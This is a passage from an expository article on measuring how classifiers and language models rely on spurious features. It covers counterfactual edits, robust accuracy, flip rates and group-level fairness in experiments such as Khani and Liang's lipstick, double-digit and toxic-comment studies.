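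Khani and Liang restrict s to an interval because the robust error could otherwise be infinite. They derive this interval from a limit on the size of the core features. In practice, the limits on s could come from the range of values that occur in real data. A robust accuracy for a numerical feature means little unless the limits are reported with it.

### How researchers check the edits

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) test text classifiers by making small edits that should remove a feature from a text and preserve its label. They define each feature as an expression that is true or false of a text, such as whether the second of two sentences contains a word from a list of negations. GPT-4o writes the edit, code checks that the feature is gone, and Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, judges whether the label still applies. If an edit fails, GPT-4o receives feedback along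 with its earlier attempts and writes another.

The procedure can handle even negation words, because GPT-4o may rephrase the sentence instead of deleting the word. For example, "will not grow" could become "will stay the same". This preserves the label but changes more of the wording, and Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit can't hold every other property of the text fixed.

A human reviewer then audited 100 edits that had passed, five for each of 20 features. The edits preserved the label in 45 of 50 sentence pairs and 49 of 50 comments, and correctly removed the feature in 98 of the 100 texts. The five failures among the sentence pairs were borderline cases, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and all 50 pairs would pass under a more lenient standard. With a sample of 100, the true share of edits that change the label could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%.

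Five edits per feature are few for a difficult feature. UNMASK's list for toxic comments includes derogatory words like "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered a BERT classifier's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 percentage points, the largest drop for any feature. But insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so the drop is evidence of a shortcut only if the edited comments were still as rude as the originals.

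*Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses human raters to decide whether two texts should get the same label. Raters are instructed to consider only whether it would cause harm if a toxicity classifier treated the texts differently. The texts need not be equivalent or even true. For example, "I hate white people" and "I hate straight people" should get the same label.

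Software can check which parts of a photograph have changed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compared 480 pairs of images in which only the face should have differed. The average difference was 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. The backgrounds evidently changed little, but this check can't detect an unwanted change of expression, because that would be inside the face region.

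Jung and colleagues had five new annotators check whether blond hair, gray hair and smiles were unchanged in the pairs kept after the first round. On average, these attributes were unchanged in 95.98% of the CelebA pairs and 93.75% of the LFW pairs. So roughly 4% to 6% of these checks still found an unwanted change, even after the researchers had discarded more than two-thirds of the edits.

### What faulty edits do to the score

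Suppose a classifier ignores the spurious feature and gets every original item right, but 6% of the edits accidentally alter the core features enough to change the true label. On those copies the classifier correctly gives the new label, but the tester marks it wrong because it doesn't match the original label. With one edited copy per item, the classifier appears to have a gap of 6 percentage points when the real gap is zero. The false gap is usually smaller for a less accurate classifier, because items it already gets wrong can't add to the gap.

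More edits per item give more chances for a fault. The size of the false gap then depends on whether the faults fall on the same items:

| Edited copies per item | Faults all on the same items | Faults independent | Faults never on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 11.6 points | 12 points |
| 9 | 6 points | 42.7 points | 54 points |
| 16 | 6 points | 62.8 points | 96 points |

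A tester needs nine edited copies of an example to replace a digit with each of the other digits, and 16 to replace one of 17 identity terms with each of the others. With that many copies, an error rate that seems tolerable for a single edit can dominate the measurement.

Asymmetric counterfactuals, where changing the feature also changes the correct answer, distort the score differently. A classifier that ignores identity terms gives "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" the same answer, so it shows no gap, even though one of the answers is probably wrong. A classifier that correctly tells the two apart gets no credit for the pair. Including such pairs therefore favors models that ignore the feature even where it matters.

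A faulty edit can also hide reliance. If the edit fails to remove the feature, the classifier still receives the old value and will probably give the same answer, even if it relies on the feature.

Testers can estimate the false part of the gap without checking every edit. An item adds to the gap only if the classifier was right on the original and wrong on at least one copy, so testers need to read only a random sample of those items. If a test on 10,000 comments gives a gap of 15 points, 1,500 comments meet that condition. If a reader checks 200 of these and finds 40 in which every copy the classifier got wrong was a faulty edit, then about a fifth of the gap, or 3 points, is false.

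## What the gap between standard and robust accuracy counts

Two questions about each test item explain the gap. Does the model answer correctly with the feature's actual value, and does it answer correctly under every other permitted value? The ten photographs from earlier fall into four outcomes:

| | Right under every other value | Wrong under at least one other value |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the actual value | 5 photographs | 3 photographs |
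| Wrong with the actual value | 1 photograph | 1 photograph |

Standard accuracy is the total of the top row, or 80%. Robust accuracy is the top left cell alone, or 50%. The gap between them is the top right cell, or 30%, which is the share of items that the model gets right as they stand but wrong under some other value of the spurious feature.

When each item has only one edit, researchers can count these items directly. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on 677 pairs of mathematics problems. The second problem in each pair is the first with the characters renamed or a number rewritten, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". The paper calls a pair a flip if the model solves the original but not the edited version, so the share of flips is the gap.

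The photograph in the bottom left cell is one that the classifier would have got right on the other background. Including it gives the best-case accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right under at least one value, which is 90% here. Best-case accuracy minus robust accuracy is 40%, the share of items whose correctness changes with the background. The gap of 30 points covers only the losses. (If the feature has more than two values, some items in the bottom right cell may also be right under one of them, so best-case accuracy has to be computed separately.)

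*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the same three accuracies for paraphrased questions. Wording need not correlate with the answer, so it isn't strictly a spurious feature, but the arithmetic is the same. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the problems in their original wording, and 70.0% of the problems were solved in every wording.

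Some of that 24-point gap may come from faulty paraphrases. Each problem had more than eight paraphrases on average, and human annotators agreed with the automatic check of their meaning only 92.4% of the time. When the researchers required a second language model to approve each paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7%, but the difference between best-case and robust accuracy remained substantial.

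### What a positive gap proves, and what a zero gap doesn't

If the gap is positive, the model gets at least one item right with the feature's actual value s and wrong with another value s′. The core features z are the same in both versions, so M(z, s) ≠ M(z, s′), and the model relies on the feature for that item. This proof assumes that the edit changed only the feature and preserved the label, and that the model is deterministic. A model that answers partly at random can produce a gap without relying on the feature.

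A model can rely entirely on the feature and still have a gap of zero. The classifier that looks only for water bases every answer on the background, but its gap changes with the mix of photographs in the test set. The gap was 90 points with 900 aligned and 100 conflicting photographs, and it would be 50 points with equal numbers of each. On conflicting photographs alone, the classifier has no correct answers to lose, so its gap is zero.

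Khani and Liang report that the full model of their lipstick classifier has standard and robust accuracies of 33.3% among people who wear earrings but no lipstick. The core model classifies 59.1% of these people correctly. The earrings feature therefore probably causes many of the full model's errors in this group, although the two models were trained separately and may differ in other ways. The gap is still zero because it counts only correct answers that depend on the feature, not errors that the feature causes.

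The flip rate, the share of items whose answer changes with the feature, includes such errors and is 100% for the background classifier on all three test sets. It also includes changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a model must name a handwritten 3, and the spurious feature is a second digit beside it. If the model answers "5" next to a 5 and "8" next to an 8, it is copying the wrong digit, but the change in its answer affects neither its standard nor its robust accuracy. This can't happen with only two labels, because there is only one wrong answer.

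The three measures always come in the same order:

Gap ≤ share of items whose correctness changes ≤ flip rate

For the ten photographs, they are 30%, 40% and 40%. Even the flip rate misses changes in probability that don't cross the cutoff. Detecting those requires comparing the probabilities themselves, for example by averaging the size of the change over all items.

### Weak models have less to lose

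The gap can't exceed standard accuracy. A model that gets 9% of the items right can have a gap of at most 9 points, however much it relies on the feature. A partial remedy is to divide by standard accuracy:

Relative gap = (standard accuracy − robust accuracy) / standard accuracy

This is the share of the model's correct answers that depended on the feature. For the ten photographs it is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. It can reverse a comparison between models, as in these results from Faghih and colleagues on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

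| Model | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 2.1% | 7.0 points | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 25.0% | 13.3 points | 35% |

GPT-4.1 has the larger gap, but a much smaller share of its correct answers depended on the wording. The gap is more useful for estimating how many answers could become wrong if the wording changed, while the relative gap is more useful for judging how far we can trust a correct answer.

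The relative gap is unreliable when a model gets very few questions right. On the same questions, Qwen-2.5 7B, a small open model, got about five out of 1,124 right, so a single question would move its relative gap by roughly 20 percentage points. Qwen-3 0.6B got none right, so its relative gap is undefined. Two models also get different questions right, and the weaker model's correct answers may include more lucky guesses. Like the gap itself, the relative gap leaves out every item whose original version the model gets wrong.

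### Average accuracy can stay still while answers change

Swapping all ten backgrounds in the earlier example understated the losses, because accuracy after a change also includes the gains:

Accuracy after the change = standard accuracy − losses + gains

If accuracy changes by more than chance would explain, that is evidence that the model relies on the feature. Unchanged accuracy is poor evidence that it doesn't, because equal gains and losses cancel out.

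Faghih and colleagues found a case where gains and losses cancel exactly, using Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Their percentages imply that the model was right on 65 of 385 questions in the original wording. When each question was scored by the model's most common result across all wordings, the total was again 65, but the model had lost 22 of the original 65 and gained 22 others. Another 45 questions moved between a wrong answer and a refusal, which does not affect accuracy.

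*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for making small edits to text, reports a similar result for swaps between easily confused words. The swaps had almost no net effect on any model's accuracy, but they changed around fifty of each model's answers.

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless invented text in front of exam questions. They asked each question 20 times with such text and 20 times without it, to estimate how the chance of a correct answer changed. They calculated the average size of this change, regardless of direction, and the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. They subtracted from both figures an estimate of what random variation alone would produce.

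The meaningless text did not change GPT-4.1's average accuracy of 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. But the chance of a correct answer rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points per question, and it dropped by 19.7 points on the worst-affected tenth of questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose by 8.5 points, which alone would suggest that the text helped, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 21.5 points.

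Weak models also look more stable on these measures than they are. GPT-4.1 moved by only 1.0 point on the average question of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but it was right just 3.8% of the time to begin with. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a small change can partly reflect a lack of room to change.

### SURE: counting wins and losses separately

*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that look up documents related to a question and have a language model answer from them. The documents can present the same facts in simple or academic prose, and as plain text or HTML.

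They first compared real passages that differed in properties such as length and reading ease. Marking answers right or wrong was too coarse to pick up the effects, so they used the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Those passages also differed in several ways at once. To isolate each feature, the researchers built a framework called SURE, which makes controlled changes of five types:

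- **Style:** a language model simplifies the passage or makes it more complex.
- **Source:** a language model paraphrases it. This can be the model under test or a different one.
- **Sentence order:** the sentences are in reverse order, random order or an order that a language model prefers.
- **Format:** the passage becomes JSON, HTML, YAML or Markdown.
- **Metadata:** the passage gains a timestamp or a link to Wikipedia or Twitter.

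The researchers started with 1,000 questions, half of which Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, could answer from memory, and retrieved 100 Wikipedia passages for each. To check that changes to the passages preserved their meaning, they had a language model judge whether the original and changed versions implied each other. They also discarded passages that had gained or lost the correct answer. The model under test then answered from both versions, and an answer counted as right if it contained one of the listed correct answers.

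SURE's lose rate is the share of pairs in which the model is right with the original passage and wrong with the changed one. The win rate is the share that go from wrong to right, and the robustness rate is the share whose correctness stays the same. For a single edit, the lose rate is the gap between standard accuracy, measured on the original passages, and robust accuracy, the share of pairs the model gets right in both versions.

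These are some of the results for Mistral on questions it could answer from memory, with passages that contained the answer. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Lose rate | Win rate | Robustness rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML format | 70.8 | 65.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 87.0 | 61.5 |
| Random sentence order | 69.9 | 69.1 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 91.9 | 65.4 |
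| Simpler style | 73.0 | 73.4 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 85.0 | 65.7 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 71.8 | 72.4 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 87.6 | 65.9 |
| Twitter link | 65.0 | 66.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 62.4 |

Wins exceed losses in the last three rows. Simplifying the passages raised accuracy slightly, but it changed whether the model was right in 15% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, benefited more clearly from Markdown, with a win rate of 5.5% and a lose rate of 2.3%. Yang and colleagues conclude that spurious features can sometimes be beneficial. That is true of the average, but some answers still depended on the format. (The models' answers also had a little randomness, so a few of these changes may be due to chance.)

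Each row compares only two versions of a passage, so it doesn't give the gap against all four formats together. Mistral's lose rates for the four were 8.0%, 9.3%, 4.8% and 4.0%. The combined gap is at least the largest of these rates and at most their sum, so it lies between 9.3 and 26.1 points. The exact figure depends on how much the answers lost under each format overlap.

A model can also get a high robustness rate by being consistently wrong. When Mistral didn't know the answer and the passage didn't contain it, its robustness rate was above 98% for every change, because it nearly always failed with both versions.

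Even when a model gets some answers right, the choice of measure can change which condition it seems more robust in. For questions that Mistral could answer from memory, simplifying a passage gave a robustness rate of 85.0% if the passage contained the answer and 91.6% if it didn't. The lose rate was also lower without the answer, at 4.5% against 7.3%. But the model seemed more robust without the answer only because it had fewer correct answers to lose. Its original accuracy was 10.8% without the answer and 73.0% with it, so the relative gap was 41% without the answer and 10% with it.

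### Counterfactual invariance is a stricter demand

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, require every prediction to stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Let X(s) be the input as it would have been if the spurious feature had taken the value s and nothing else had interfered. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if, except in cases with probability zero:

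f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′

If f returns a probability, the probability can't change either. An invariant predictor therefore has a flip rate and a gap of zero, provided that the feature's value doesn't affect the label. But a predictor with these values isn't necessarily invariant, for the reasons above.

Researchers can't usually observe the same text with a different value of the feature, so Veitch and colleagues look for signs of invariance in ordinary data. In tasks where the label influences the text, as when a reviewer's opinion of a film shapes the review, an invariant predictor's output must be statistically independent of the feature among items with the same label. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives similar conditions for a wider range of causal structures.

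Passing such a test doesn't prove invariance. The hypothetical bird classifier that was 80% accurate in all four groups would pass, because its predictions for each kind of bird have the same distribution on both backgrounds. But swapping the background changes its answer on 40% of the photographs.

The condition can still be useful in training. Veitch and colleagues added meaningless suffixes to common words in clothing reviews, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy", and made the suffix correlate with the rating. They penalized a classifier during training if its predictions for reviews with the same rating differed between the suffixes. With this penalty, swapping the suffix changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels.

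### When the invariant predictor is best in the worst case

If the feature is a separate input, as in Khani and Liang's definition, no model can have higher robust accuracy than the best invariant one. Fixing the second input of any model M(z, s) at one value, such as "water", gives a model that ignores the real background and is therefore invariant. This new model is right on every item that M gets right under all backgrounds, so its accuracy is at least M's robust accuracy. Although such a model exists, a particular training method may not find it.

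Veitch and colleagues consider a different worst case. They let the correlation between the feature and the label change from one population to another, while the causal relationships and the proportions of the labels stay fixed. The minimax predictor is the one whose average loss is smallest in the population that is worst for it. They prove that the best invariant predictor is also minimax, for squared error or cross-entropy loss (a standard penalty on predicted probabilities), under three conditions:

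1. The association is purely spurious. Once we know the feature and the part of the input that it doesn't affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.
2. Every value of the feature that occurs appears with at least two different labels.
3. The causal structure is suitable. Either the label influences the input, or the input influences the label and the correlation with the feature comes from only one source. That source can be the way people selected the examples, or a common cause whose effect on the label is simply added to that of the input.

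This is because a predictor can gain accuracy from the spurious feature only when the correlation has a particular direction. The second condition ensures that some items have the opposite pairing, and in a population with enough of them, using the feature lowers accuracy. In an experiment with product reviews, Veitch and colleagues reversed the correlation between a review's sentiment and its helpfulness rating. An ordinarily trained classifier then did worse than chance, while classifiers trained with the appropriate penalty did better.

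Invariance can be too strict if the first condition fails. Veitch and colleagues describe enthusiastic reviewers who write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. A predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore any detail that enthusiasm produced. In an extreme case, enthusiasm alone determines how detailed a review is, and that detail alone determines whether the review is helpful. A predictor that uses the detail is then right in every population, while the invariant one can at best predict the overall rate of helpful reviews. Robust accuracy would also be the wrong measure here, because changing the enthusiasm changes the correct label.

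Whether the invariant predictor is best also depends on which populations are possible. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) considers a set of inputs whose relationship to the label stays fixed while almost everything else may change. In that setting, the best predictor that uses only those inputs is optimal in the worst case, including for classification. If the possible changes are more limited, a predictor that also uses other inputs may do better.

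Even the relationship between the core features and the label can change if the data omit one of the label's causes, as *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out. Suppose the risk of a disease depends on smoking and age, but a hospital's records don't include age. In an older population, a smoker's average risk is higher, so a predictor that uses smoking alone becomes inaccurate. Gray hair doesn't cause the disease, but it is correlated with age, so a predictor that also uses it may do better in both populations.

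## Which groups gain from the shortcut and which lose

In Khani and Liang's lipstick experiment, the shortcut raises accuracy for some people and lowers it for others. The label is whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings. Among people with earrings, 4.6 times as many wear lipstick as don't, while among people without earrings, 1.8 times as many go without lipstick as wear it.

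A Stanford AI Lab summary explains that the researchers turned each photograph into one long list of numbers and added a yes-or-no entry for earrings, multiplied by a tuned constant. The full model, a two-layer neural network with 128 hidden units, received the list with this entry, and the core model received it without. The researchers trained both on 1,000 labeled photographs, tested them on 10,000 and averaged the results of 50 runs. All figures are percentages:

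| Group | Share of photographs | Full model, standard accuracy | Full model, robust accuracy | Core model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings (aligned) | 52.0 | 85.4 | 58.7 | 82.0 |
| Only earrings (conflicting) | 3.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Only lipstick (conflicting) | 28.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both lipstick and earrings (aligned) | 15.8 | 95.0 | 76.4 | 84.1 |
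| All | 100 | 83.5 | 66.7 | 82.5 |

The core model has only one accuracy column because its standard and robust accuracy are the same. The reported standard deviations are all 1 point or less, so chance differences between runs can't explain the large contrasts.

The full model's gap is 16.8 points, which means that about a fifth of its correct answers depended on the earrings entry. Each group's contribution to this gap is its own gap multiplied by its share of the photographs. People with neither lipstick nor earrings contribute 0.520 × 26.7 = 13.9 points, and people with both contribute 0.158 × 18.6 = 2.9 points, which together account for the whole gap. The two conflicting groups make up almost a third of the photographs and contribute nothing.

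### Why two of the gaps are exactly zero

The zeros make sense if the earrings entry pushes every photograph's score in the same direction. If a model gives lipstick a probability p, its log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above 50%. Suppose that the entry adds an amount λ(s) to the log-odds, and that this amount is the same for every photograph:

Log-odds of lipstick = a(z) + λ(s)

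Here a(z) is the part of the score that comes from the photograph. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive this form for text classifiers. They assume that the core features and the spurious feature are independent among items with the same label, that the model's probabilities match those in its training data, and that edits change only the spurious feature. Bayes' rule then says that learning s multiplies the odds by the ratio of two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

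λ(s) = log [P(s, given lipstick) / P(s, given no lipstick)]

The group sizes in the table imply that 35.4% of people with lipstick wear earrings, compared with 6.1% of people without it, so λ(yes) = log 5.77 = 1.75. The shares without earrings are 64.6% and 93.9%, so λ(no) = log 0.69 = −0.37.

Since λ(yes) is greater than λ(no), "yes" always makes the answer "lipstick" more likely. The worst value is therefore "yes" for a person without lipstick and "no" for a person with lipstick. Everyone in the only-earrings and only-lipstick groups already has their worst value, so switching the entry can correct a wrong answer but can't make a right one wrong, and the gap for these groups is zero. In the aligned groups, every photograph already has its best value, so the only change a switch can make is to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

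The experiment probably doesn't satisfy the assumptions behind the formula for λ(s). A celebrity's sex affects both make-up and jewelry and is usually visible in the photograph, so the photograph and the earrings entry are unlikely to be independent even among people with the same label. A network trained on 1,000 examples won't match the true probabilities either. But the zeros need only a weaker condition, that changing "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from "lipstick" to "no lipstick". Standard and robust accuracy agree to one decimal place in both conflicting groups, so at most about one photograph in a thousand can have violated it. (The same two groups also had zero gaps in a second model, which received another spurious feature as well.)

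### Switching the entry and retraining without it

The full model's reliance on earrings harms people who wear only earrings and people who wear only lipstick. Khani and Liang's core model, which doesn't use the earrings entry, is 25.8 points more accurate for the first group and 5.6 points more accurate for the second. They write that the reliance helps some groups, but these results contradict their claim that it "does not have any effect" on others, such as people who wear only earrings. The gap doesn't show this harm because both groups' entries are already the most misleading ones available.

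The next table compares two interventions on the full model. The first gives each photograph the worst earrings entry, and the second retrains the model without any earrings entry. The table's second column shows how much the entry pushes the model toward the right answer, calculated from the formula for λ(s).

| Group | Push toward the right answer, in log-odds | Change in accuracy with the worst entry | Change in accuracy after retraining |
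|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.37 | −26.7 points | −3.4 points |
| Only lipstick | −0.37 | 0 | +5.6 points |
| Both | +1.75 | −18.6 points | −10.9 points |
| Only earrings | −1.75 | 0 | +25.8 points |

People with neither lipstick nor earrings lose 26.7 points when the entry is switched, but only 3.4 when the model is retrained without it. The correct entry helps them slightly, by 0.37, and retraining removes no more than that. Switching the entry removes that help and also adds a push of 1.75 in the wrong direction, for a total change of 2.12.

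The formula also fits the last column, where retraining changes accuracy much more in the two groups with earrings. Earrings are strong evidence of lipstick because few people without lipstick wear them, but many people who wear lipstick have no earrings, so the absence of earrings is only weak evidence against it.

We can therefore mean two things when we ask whether a group benefits from a feature. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn them into separate tests for medical models that use attributes such as age and sex. Let R_g be the error rate for group g. A group benefits in the first sense if its error is no higher than it would be under a model trained without the attribute:

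R_g(model trained without the attribute) − R_g(model with the group's true value) ≥ 0

It benefits in the second sense if no other group's value would give it a lower error:

R_g(model with another group's value) − R_g(model with the group's true value) ≥ 0

They call the first condition rationality and the second envy-freeness. Testing both requires training only one additional model. A group for which either condition fails has a reason to withhold or misreport its information.

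Suriyakumar and colleagues define groups by the attribute alone, whereas the CelebA table also divides people by label. If we combine the table's groups across labels, the full model is right about 84.1% of people with earrings and the core model about 79.7%. For people without earrings, the figures are 83.3% and 83.1%. Both groups pass the first test, but people without earrings pass by only 0.2 percentage points.

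They also pass the second test. Even if switching the entry corrected every error in the conflicting groups, accuracy after the switch would be only about 80.6% for people with earrings and 73.4% for those without. So the full model meets both conditions for people with and without earrings, even though it misclassifies two-thirds of those who wear earrings without lipstick. The overall accuracy for people with earrings doesn't reveal this because far more of them wear lipstick than don't.

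Dividing people by the label also rules out one remedy. When a group gets worse predictions from a model that uses its attribute, Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest giving the group predictions from whichever model works better for it. A clinic can do this for women over 60 because it knows who they are before it makes a prediction, but nobody can do it for people who wear earrings and no lipstick, because identifying them requires knowing whether they wear lipstick, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

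### What each intervention can get wrong

Statisticians have long argued over a similar choice in measuring how important a feature is to a model. One method shuffles the feature's values among the test items and measures how much worse the trained model performs. Another removes the feature and retrains the model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, compared them on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Five of their ten features had the same effect on the outcome, but two of these five were strongly correlated with each other.

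With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the two correlated features above the other three. Removing a feature and training a new model ranked the correlated pair lower, because the new model could get much of the missing feature's information from the other. Neither method showed that the features had equal effects.

Hooker and Mentch attribute the problem with shuffling to extrapolation. If a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for cases absent from its training data. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) limits how far the shuffled values can move and reports that this identifies the important features much better.

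Switching the earrings entry raises the same concern. A training set of 1,000 photographs with the proportions in the table has about 34 people who wear earrings but no lipstick. Switching the entry puts all 5,200 test photographs that show neither into this rare combination. The robust accuracy of 58.7% measures how the model treats those inputs, but it may depend heavily on how the network generalized from a few dozen examples.

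Retraining has the opposite weakness. Earrings and other things that go with them are often visible in the photograph, so the core model can partly replace the missing entry. Its accuracy is a fair baseline for a model that lacks the entry, but it doesn't measure how well a model would do if it ignored earrings altogether.

### Group sizes decide the average

Retraining without the earrings entry lowers overall accuracy by 1.0 point, or 100 photographs in a test set of 10,000. Gains in two groups partly offset larger losses in the other two. The core model gets about 177 fewer photographs right in the group with neither lipstick nor earrings and 172 fewer in the group with both. It gets about 161 more right among people with only lipstick and 88 more among people with only earrings.

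The full model is therefore more accurate on this mix of people, but a different mix could reverse the result. If all four groups had equal weight, the core model would average 77.6% accuracy and the full model 73.3%. Conflicting photographs make up 32.2% of the total. If that share rose to 40%, with the proportions within the aligned and conflicting sets unchanged, the two models would be equally accurate.

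Equal weighting also favors some photographs over others, because each one in the only-earrings group counts about 15 times as much as each one in the group with neither. That is reasonable for measuring how a model treats each kind of person, but not for estimating how many mistakes it will make on similar photographs.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports the equally weighted average of group accuracies alongside worst-group accuracy. For some of its models, the average was about 50% and the worst group's accuracy was almost zero. With two aligned and two conflicting groups, this means the models got nearly everything right in the aligned groups and nearly everything wrong in the conflicting ones. Yet the models often had perfect accuracy on the conflicting items they were trained on, because they had overfitted to them,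 so a developer who checked group accuracy only on the training data would have missed the problem.

In medical prediction too, average accuracy can improve while some groups do worse. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a model to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnea. Adding age and sex as inputs lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell most for women under 30, from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60. These are errors on the training data, though the same effects appeared on test data.

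Part of the explanation may be that their model adds one fixed amount for age group and another for sex. They illustrate this with an invented population of 101 people. All 25 young men and all 25 old women are ill, while all 24 young women and all 27 old men are healthy. A model that doesn't use age or sex predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 errors. The best model that adds a fixed amount for being young and another for being female makes only 24 errors, but they fall on all 24 young women. Both additions raise these women's predicted risk, and the model cannot represent that people who are both young and female are healthy.

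It can be hard to establish whether a small group really loses. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) predicted which intensive-care patients would stay in hospital for more than three days. Adding age and race raised overall accuracy by 0.26 percentage points but lowered it by 2.16 points among the 696 nonwhite patients aged 18 to 45. They proved that, with these data, any test of whether every group gained at least 0.2 points would have a worst-case error probability above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing.

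The minimum group size in their formula depends strongly on the size of the effect. Bringing that limit down to 25% with four equal groups and a target of 0.2 points would require about 400,000 patients in each group. For an effect of 25 points, the minimum is 27. The only-earrings group has about 340 test photographs and a difference of 25.8 points between the models, so its loss is not in serious doubt.

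### Ten digits instead of two values

With more than two values, a conflicting item need not already have the worst one. Khani and Liang's second dataset, Double-MNIST, places two handwritten digits side by side. The model has to name the left digit, and the spurious feature is the label of the right digit, which usually matches. The network has the same design as in the lipstick experiment and again learns from 1,000 labeled examples. All figures are percentages:

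| Group | Full model, standard accuracy | Full model, robust accuracy | Core model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit twice (aligned) | 96.6 | 49.6 | 94.8 |
| Different digits (conflicting) | 53.4 | 24.4 | 64.1 |
| All | 92.7 | 47.3 | 92.1 |

The paper gives the conflicting group's share as 10%, though the overall figures fit about 9% better.

Accuracy in the conflicting group falls by 29.0 points when the right digit's label can take any of its ten values. The original label was misleading, but a different one can mislead the model more. For example, if an untidy 3 looks a little like an 8, the model may classify it correctly when the right digit's label is 5, since the 3 doesn't look much like a 5, but answer "8" when that label changes to 8.

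The aligned group loses more in percentage points (47.0 against 29.0), but the conflicting group loses a larger share of its correct answers. About 54% of the conflicting group's correct answers depended on the right digit's label, compared with 49% in the aligned group.

With retraining, by contrast, the core model is 10.7 points more accurate than the full model in the conflicting group and only 1.8 points less accurate in the aligned group. The full model is still 0.6 points more accurate overall because more than nine in ten images are aligned.

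The core model most likely uses the picture of the right digit, though its robust accuracy can't show this. Its gap is zero because it doesn't receive that digit's label, but it does receive the picture. Khani and Liang paired the digits at random, so the left digits should be equally easy to read in both groups. Yet the core model is 30.7 points less accurate when the digits differ.

### Removing identity terms

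The third dataset consists of Wikipedia comments, where the spurious feature is one of 17 identity terms. Khani and Liang used about 11,000 comments containing these terms, 500 of them as labeled training examples. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up a weight for each word. The full model had a standard accuracy of 90.1% and a robust accuracy of 74.9%. The core model, which received the same placeholder in place of every identity term, scored 89.0%.

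They then divided the comments into 34 groups, one toxic and one harmless for each term. The true positive rate is the share of toxic comments that a model catches, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless comments that it lets through. For the full model, the largest difference in true positive rate between any two terms was 70.1 points. Removing the terms reduced it to 28.4 points. The largest difference in true negative rate fell from 20.5 points to 1.8.

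Accuracy changed most on comments containing "gay", rising by 19 points on the harmless ones and falling by 40 points on the toxic ones. A gay user who writes about their own life may therefore be less likely to have a comment wrongly flagged, but more likely to encounter abuse that the classifier has missed. Some of the 40-point drop may reflect labeling mistakes, since Khani and Liang found apparent bias in the labels. For example, one comment that raters had marked as toxic said that a named user "is gay".

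Removing identity terms doesn't always bring groups closer together. Garg and colleagues also replaced the terms with a placeholder, but measured the average difference between pairs of terms instead of the largest. The difference in true negative rate fell from 8.4 to 3.9 points, but the difference in true positive rate rose from 8.2 to 11.4. Mildly penalizing the model during training for changing its score when an identity term changes reduced the differences to 5.8 and 7.8 points, but stronger penalties widened the difference in true positive rate. The two studies used different models, data and measures, so it is hard to say which of these explains the disagreement.

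In both studies, a model that ignores identity terms treats comments that differ only in those terms the same way, but it still works less well for some groups than for others. This is the difference between individual and group fairness. Khani and Liang note that comparing error rates between groups guarantees nothing to any individual. Treating individuals alike does not guarantee equal error rates between groups either, since the accuracy of their core model for lipstick varies by group.

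### When the disadvantaged group has the smallest gap

Group comparisons are easier to interpret if every group has the same test sentences. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate speech classifiers, and filled each with the names of seven groups of people in turn. They then calculated each group's excess error, meaning its error rate minus the average error rate of the other six groups.

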